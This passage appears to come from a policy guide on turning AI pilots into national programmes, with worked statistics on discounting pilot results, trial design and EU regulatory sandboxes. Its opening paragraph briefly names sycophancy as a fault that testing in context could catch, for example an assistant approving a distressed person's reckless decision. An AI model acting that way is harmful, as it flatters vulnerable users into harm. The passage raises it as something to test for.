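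Testing in context is the local practice with the most to offer, as long as nobody mistakes it for a test of capability. The organisations in Singapore's pilot tested whole applications against the risks of a particular setting. Such a test could catch faults like sycophancy that a general examination of the model could miss. A mental health charity planning to use GPT-4o might have written conversations in which a distressed person asks the assistant to approve a reckless decision, then asked experienced counsellors to judge whole conversations, regardless of what users thought of them. Frontier developers could run the same kind of test for the ways people already use their models, starting with a regular check of what those uses are.

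## Set the discount and design the next stage

The earlier checks show the minister which way a pilot's result is likely to be wrong. To judge whether a national programme's benefit will exceed its cost, the minister also has to discount the local result, lowering the estimate and adding uncertainty to it before applying it nationally.

### Work out the average discount

In a hypothetical pilot, an AI assistant raises the share of requests a city resolves at first contact by 12 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, is 4 points. A national version would need to raise that share by at least 3 points to be worth its cost.

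Two other numbers matter as much as the 12. Comparable programmes gained 2 points on average after going national, with a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of them fell between −1 and 5. The effect of the same kind of tool also varies between sites, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The pilot covered one city, so even a perfect measurement there would leave the national average uncertain.

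To combine these numbers, the minister squares each standard error or deviation to get a variance. Independent sources of uncertainty add up as variances, so the variance of the pilot, as evidence about the whole country, is:

`4² + 5² = 16 + 25 = 41`

The variance for the comparable programmes is 3² = 9. Statisticians call one divided by the variance the precision, and they weight each piece of evidence by its share of the total precision. For the pilot that share is:

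`w = (1/41) / (1/41 + 1/9) = 9 / (9 + 41) = 0.18`

The national estimate starts from the comparable programmes' average and moves 18% of the way towards the pilot's result:

`2 + 0.18 × (12 − 2) = 3.8`

The variance of this estimate is 7.38 (one divided by the total precision), which gives a standard deviation of about 2.7. The threshold of 3 is 0.8 below the estimate, or 0.29 standard deviations. About 62% of a bell curve lies above that point, which is the programme's chance of being worth its cost.

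Now suppose the city volunteered, and in earlier projects volunteers did about 4 points better than other places. The minister subtracts 4 from the pilot's result before combining it with the rest:

`2 + 0.18 × (8 − 2) = 3.1`

The chance of beating the threshold falls to 51%. Taking 4 points off the pilot lowers the national estimate by only 0.7 points, because the estimate depends mostly on the other programmes. The 4-point discount is also a guess. If it could easily be wrong by 3 points either way, the minister adds another 9 to the pilot's variance. The national estimate then becomes 2.9 points, with a 49% chance of beating the threshold.

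The minister should first reweight the pilot for the country's mix of people, then subtract only the part of the volunteers' advantage that their age or income does not explain. Otherwise the result is discounted twice for the city's youth and wealth. If staff estimated the gain from memory, the standard error is too small, and the minister should enlarge it or measure the gain again.

A result so close to the threshold is a reason to learn more before committing. At 3.8 points, going ahead would bring an expected surplus of 0.8 points over the cost. If a minister could learn the true national gain first and cancel the programme whenever it fell short, the expected surplus would be about 1.5 points. No trial could be that accurate, but information could add up to about 0.7 points, nearly as much as the programme's own expected surplus.

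### Choose the comparable programmes

The weakest step is deciding which past programmes count as comparable. Forecasters call this set of programmes a reference class, and no formula selects it. The rows below apply different invented reference classes to the same pilot.

| Comparable programmes | Their average gain and standard deviation | National estimate | Chance of beating 3 | After subtracting 4 for site selection |
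|---|---|---|---|---|
| National digital services of all kinds | 2 ± 3 | 3.8 | 62% | 3.1, or 51% |
| The few AI assistants whose national results are known | 5 ± 3 | 6.3 | 88% | 5.5, or 83% |
| Programmes that needed many agencies to change how they work | 0 ± 2 | 1.1 | 16% | 0.7, or 12% |
| A mixed set with little in common | 2 ± 6 | 6.7 | 80% | 4.8, or 66% |

An honest official could defend any of these sets, yet the estimated chance of success ranges from 16% to 88% across them. The assistant's sponsors would probably prefer the second set and the finance ministry the third. The least informative comparison, in the last row, gives the highest estimate because the calculation relies more on the pilot, including any flaws in it, when past programmes provide little information.

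The nudge trials described earlier show how much the choice of comparison matters. If the pilot had tested a reminder letter, the minister could have compared it with the trials in academic journals, where the average effect was 8.7 points, or with the complete records of the government teams, where it was 1.4. If the standard deviation stays at 3, the national estimate is 9.3 points using the journal trials and 3.3 using the government records. A list of everything an agency has started is therefore more useful than a larger collection of published successes.

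Measured results also vary more than true effects, because they include estimation error. If the comparable programmes' results have a standard deviation of 3 and each has a standard error of 2, the variance of the true effects is about 9 − 4 = 5. Using 5 instead of 9 alone lowers the first estimate from 3.8 to 3.1.

Past programmes may also be a poor guide to a technology that improves quickly. A minister who expects a better model by the national launch can raise the pilot's figure, but should also add uncertainty for that forecast. The bell curve is another simplification, since a programme that overwhelms its staff can do far worse than the curve implies.

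It helps to choose the comparable programmes before anyone has seen the pilot's result, and to give the choice to someone whose budget does not depend on it. The minister can then check which decision follows from each of two or three reasonable sets. If the decision is the same under all of them, the choice of set doesn't matter. If it changes, as it does here, the minister should run a better trial rather than keep debating the comparison.

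### Limit exposure when an average will not do

The average gain in a pilot is no guide to the risk of a rare disaster that the pilot never recorded. Because of that risk, the minister can limit how many people use the service until there is more evidence.

The rule of three turns this into a number. After n clean conversations, if the minister would accept at most L failures in the next stage, even at the highest plausible rate of 3/n, the stage can hold m conversations:

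`m = L × n / 3`

Suppose the pilot had 3,000 clean conversations and the failure to avoid is wrong advice that costs someone a month's benefit. If the minister would accept six such cases in a stage, the next stage can have 6,000 conversations. If those are also clean, the total is 9,000 and the following stage can have 18,000. Each clean stage triples the total, so after seven clean stages beyond the pilot, the next could cover a year of national use, or 10 million conversations. This assumes that reviewers would notice a failure and that the conversations in each stage resemble those in the next.

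For a catastrophe, the same formula gives an absurdly small next stage. If a minister would accept only a 1% chance of one death, L is 0.01, and after 3,000 clean conversations the next stage could include only ten conversations. Expanding this way would never lead to a national service, so the agency has to remove the danger in some other way before it expands at all, for instance by sending every question about medicines to a pharmacist.

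Failures that wide use creates need a limit based on capacity:

`largest safe number of users = cases staff can handle per hour ÷ cases per user in the worst hour`

For the city-wide fleet in the blackout example, that is 1,200 ÷ 5 = 240 cars, less than a third of the 800 on the road. Before the blackout, the operator needed to shrink the fleet, hire more staff or reduce the number of requests per car.

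A limit can also apply to how many organisations share a model. In the earlier example, five agencies that shared one model left 10% of eligible applicants with nothing. If one agency keeps its old process, which wrongly refuses 15% of eligible applicants independently of the model, the share left with nothing falls to 1.5%. If two agencies do, it falls to about 0.2%. The real improvement would be smaller, because staff and the model will probably find some of the same cases difficult, but even one independent decision would still protect many people.

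### Lessons about rules and consent

A city's rule usually comes without a measured effect to discount. The minister can still consider separately how well the rule works when people follow it and how many people will follow it. Suppose an audit rule cuts unfair rejections by 20% at employers that comply. If 90% comply in the city, unfair rejections fall by 18%. If only 30% comply nationally, they fall by 6%. New York's experience suggests that the compliance rate deserves most of the attention, and that a regulator must investigate to find it.

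If a rule requires judgement, the minister can test whether officials apply it consistently before passing the law. Two teams of ordinary officials could separately rate the risk of the same 100 systems. If they agree on only 60, the treatment of the other 40 would depend on which official handled the case. Clearer guidance might fix that, and repeating the exercise would show whether it had. The test should include officials from a region with few technical staff, because a rule that only experts in the capital can apply will fail where most people live.

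Consent cannot be discounted in this way. If 80% of people in one city accept an assistant, the minister cannot conclude that 60% of another city has accepted it, because nobody has asked the people there. The minister has to ask again in each new place and whenever the terms change, for instance when a new supplier wants to keep people's messages.

People's choices can be evidence of consent if the choice is fair. If the assistant answers at once and the phone line takes 40 minutes, heavy use of the assistant mainly shows that people dislike waiting. An agency could learn more by making the waits similar for a few weeks and counting how many people still ask for a person. Where people have no way to refuse, as with street sensors or fraud screening, an elected body should vote on published terms after hearing from the people most likely to be affected.

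### Make the next stage resemble the country

The discount calculation also shows what kind of trial would help. The original pilot got a weight of 18%, and most of its variance came from running in a single city. The table shows the weight other trials would get against the same comparable programmes.

| Trial | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The original pilot in one city | 16 + 25 = 41 | 18% |
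| One city with an unlimited number of users | 0 + 25 = 25 | 26% |
| The original number of users, spread over ten randomly chosen sites | 16 + 25/10 = 18.5 | 33% |
| Ten randomly chosen sites, each as large as the original pilot | 41/10 = 4.1 | 69% |

Spreading the same number of users over ten sites is more useful than adding any number of users in one city, and it could settle the decision. Starting from the cautious estimate of 3.1 points, an average gain of 6 points at the ten sites would raise the chance of beating the threshold from 51% to 89%, while an average gain of 1 point would lower it to 22%.

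The sites also have to be ordinary. In their essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Al-Ubaydli and List call the usual method A/B testing, which compares no programme with the programme under nearly ideal conditions. They propose adding an "option C", which tests the programme under the conditions it would meet at scale. Designers start by asking why the idea would fail when everyone has it, and then build those reasons into the trial.

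Their example is a preschool that List and colleagues opened in Chicago Heights. An ordinary trial would have hired outstanding teachers, but thousands of schools could not all do that, so the team recruited the kind of people who would normally apply to work in such a district. Some were excellent, which let the researchers see how the curriculum did with strong teachers as well as average ones. Similarly, the smart thermostat that disappointed at scale should have been tested with the settings customers actually chose.

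For the minister's assistant, option C could mean three groups of offices:

- Offices in group A keep the existing phone line.
- Group B gets the assistant with a specialist team and freshly corrected web pages.
- Group C gets the assistant with the staff, web pages and help desk that the national budget would pay for.

Without group B, the minister couldn't tell whether a poor result in group C came from the tool or the conditions. If B gains 10 points and C gains 2, the minister learns that better pages and support add about 8 points, and can ask what it would cost to provide them everywhere.

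Al-Ubaydli and List admit that these trials cost more, but point out that expanding a useless programme can cost far more. They also worry that expensive trials would go to famous professors at elite universities, because officials want protection from blame if the trial fails. Their case relies on examples, several from List's own work, and they do not compare programmes that began with option C against programmes that did not. Their reasoning is still sound for a costly national service, but a small team testing a cheap tool that it can easily withdraw may reasonably start with an ordinary pilot. Agencies can control the total cost by following Miller's advice to be strict about which projects go beyond technical testing.

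### Expand in a random order

A national service cannot start everywhere on the same day, and evaluators can use the delay to measure the assistant's effect. Suppose 40 offices will get the assistant over nine months. A lottery divides them into four groups of ten, and a new group starts every three months. The offices still waiting show what would have happened without the assistant. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design.

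The lottery prevents the ministry from putting its richest or keenest offices first, which is what happened in China's policy experiments. It also helps with a problem peculiar to AI, which is that the supplier may update the model during the rollout. If an update in the fifth month reaches every office with the assistant at once, a change that appears in those offices but not in the waiting ones probably comes from the update, unless something else happened to the assistant that week.

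Once the last group starts, no offices are left for comparison, so the minister should see the results before then. The comparison is also weaker if residents use a neighbouring office's assistant, or if waiting offices prepare early or lose staff to those that have started. These problems don't make a lottery worse than letting the most eager offices go first.

Before each expansion, the agency can repeat its busy-day rehearsal with the load expected at the next stage. It could send all ten offices' difficult cases to the staff of two offices for a day, which would give those two about five times their normal work without adding users.

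Written stopping rules protect a trial from supporters who might overlook harm or declare success too early. The rules should name the events that stop the trial immediately, such as one dangerous answer, and those that pause it, such as a wait of more than ten minutes for a human. They should also set the date for judging the average benefit, because repeated checks can produce false positives. A team that tests for a significant difference after each of ten equal batches, at the usual 5% level, has about a 19% chance of finding one at some point even if the tool does nothing. The person with the power to stop the trial should be someone who would not be embarrassed to do so.

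The agency should also publish the plan before the trial begins and the results whatever they are. Publishing a failed trial with an explanation of what went wrong can spare other agencies the same mistake and adds to the complete record the next minister will need when choosing comparable programmes.

### What regulatory sandboxes can show

Governments increasingly offer regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator started the idea in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one for AI. In these sandboxes, companies can develop and test an AI system for a limited time under an agreed plan, sometimes in real conditions.

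Participation is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) says that companies avoid fines under the Act if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith, but remain liable for harm to other people. Small firms join for free. According to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*, the draft rules that the Commission put out for consultation in December 2025 would admit only systems that are not yet on the market or are undergoing significant changes.

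A sandbox is good at revealing where the law is unclear, what evidence a company needs to show that it complies, and how much help it needs from the regulator. It is a poor guide to how a system will perform in ordinary use, and participants also get advice from the supervisor that other companies will not have. Under the draft rules, a participant's exit report does not count as a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*.

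Supporters point to investment. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies that completed testing in the British sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which firms to admit, and investors may have preferred those firms anyway. Investment also reflects what investors think, whereas a minister would care more about whether customers were better off.

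How much the public learns from the AI sandboxes will depend on what the authorities publish. They must report every year, but under the Act an individual exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). A company whose system did badly has little reason to agree. Marcelin warns that companies may also choose the least strict sandbox, which could add another bias, since good results from a lenient country would be weak evidence about results in a strict one.

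The sandboxes offer few lessons so far. The Act originally required them to be running by 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU amended it to move the deadline to 2 August 2027 (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*). When negotiators agreed on the delay in May, only one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

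Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and by December its AI agency had used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the EU AI Act, the sort of lesson a sandbox can produce quickly. Spain's may not be the only sandbox operating, since the Future of Life Institute had listed Denmark's as operational in May 2025, but most countries have yet to start. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies capacity, coordination and attractiveness to companies as the main difficulties.

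On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states also agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in general, not only those for AI. It calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm, and gives guidance on collecting and analysing the results, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). A useful trial needs both. The recommendation is not binding, but Divissenko (2026) argues in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that it could help build a shared European culture of innovation.

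### Why governments lose what they learn

A well-designed trial is wasted if nobody uses its results. In March 2025 the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee found, in *Use of AI in Government*, that the responsible department had no systematic way to bring together lessons from AI pilots. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning AI tools, but the committee saw little evidence of successful use at scale. It warned that separate pilots would duplicate effort and cost.

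The committee asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to collect and share findings from pilots, and to explain how it would identify products worth expanding. The government agreed to both in June 2025 and set a target of May 2026 (HM Treasury, *Treasury Minutes*, 2025). It promised to evaluate a set of leading pilots, the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, and to identify the conditions that let them grow. By December the minister, Ian Murray, was citing the Exemplars and an online AI Knowledge Hub as the means of sharing lessons (parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

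Progress since then is hard to judge. Dunton's *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Treasury appointed a panel of outside advisers, including IBM, to help departments expand their use of AI more consistently. In May the department told the committee that it was delaying several other promises until the autumn or December. Beyond the Vote's summary of that update, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), covers six recommendations but not the one on pilots, so it is unclear whether the department met its May target.

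That same month the department closed four of its own pilots: Redbox (which summarised policy papers), Parlex (which searched parliamentary debates), Caddy (a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice) and Medguard (a tool for pharmacists). Murray wrote that better products had overtaken several of them and that the findings would go into the Knowledge Hub, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). Closing them may have been sensible, but the Hub should let a hospital planning its own tool for pharmacists find out how often Medguard was wrong and what its users ignored.

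Sharing results may not be enough, however, because American cities often failed to use results from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a specialist team to test redesigned letters, emails and other messages. The cities later adopted the tested message in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which messages they adopted.

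A preliminary draft of the study, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, gives the detail.

| Trials | Share whose message the city adopted |
|---|---|
| The new message did worse than the old approach | 25% |
| It did better, but chance could explain the gain | 25% |
| It did better by a statistically significant amount | 30% |
| The city already sent a message of this kind before the trial | 67% (14 of 21) |
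| The city created the message for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |

About 45% of the trials had a significant positive result, so roughly half of the messages that cities kept had no such evidence. This does not seem to be because city staff didn't know the results, since 14 of the 15 who said they remembered them recalled them correctly.

Cost doesn't explain the gap between existing and new messages well either, because the gap was about the same for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, as for paper letters. It also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that inertia is the main cause. Someone already had the job of sending the existing letter every year, so changing its wording was easy, but nobody had the job of sending a new one once the trial was over.

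The evidence on adoption comes from only 20 adopted messages, and cities that volunteer to run trials are probably keener on evidence than most. Information can also increase adoption in some settings. In one study, Brazilian mayors who heard about a successful experiment with tax letters were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt them. But an AI service is much harder to adopt than a letter because it needs a contract, money and trained staff, so a national pilot may face more inertia than the trial cities did.

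The trial should run inside a service that will continue anyway. The minister could test the assistant on the existing enquiries line, with the permanent staff, and agree before the start who will run the assistant afterwards and from which budget. The same inertia would keep a bad assistant in place, so the contract should expire on a fixed date unless someone shows from the trial's results that it is worth renewing.
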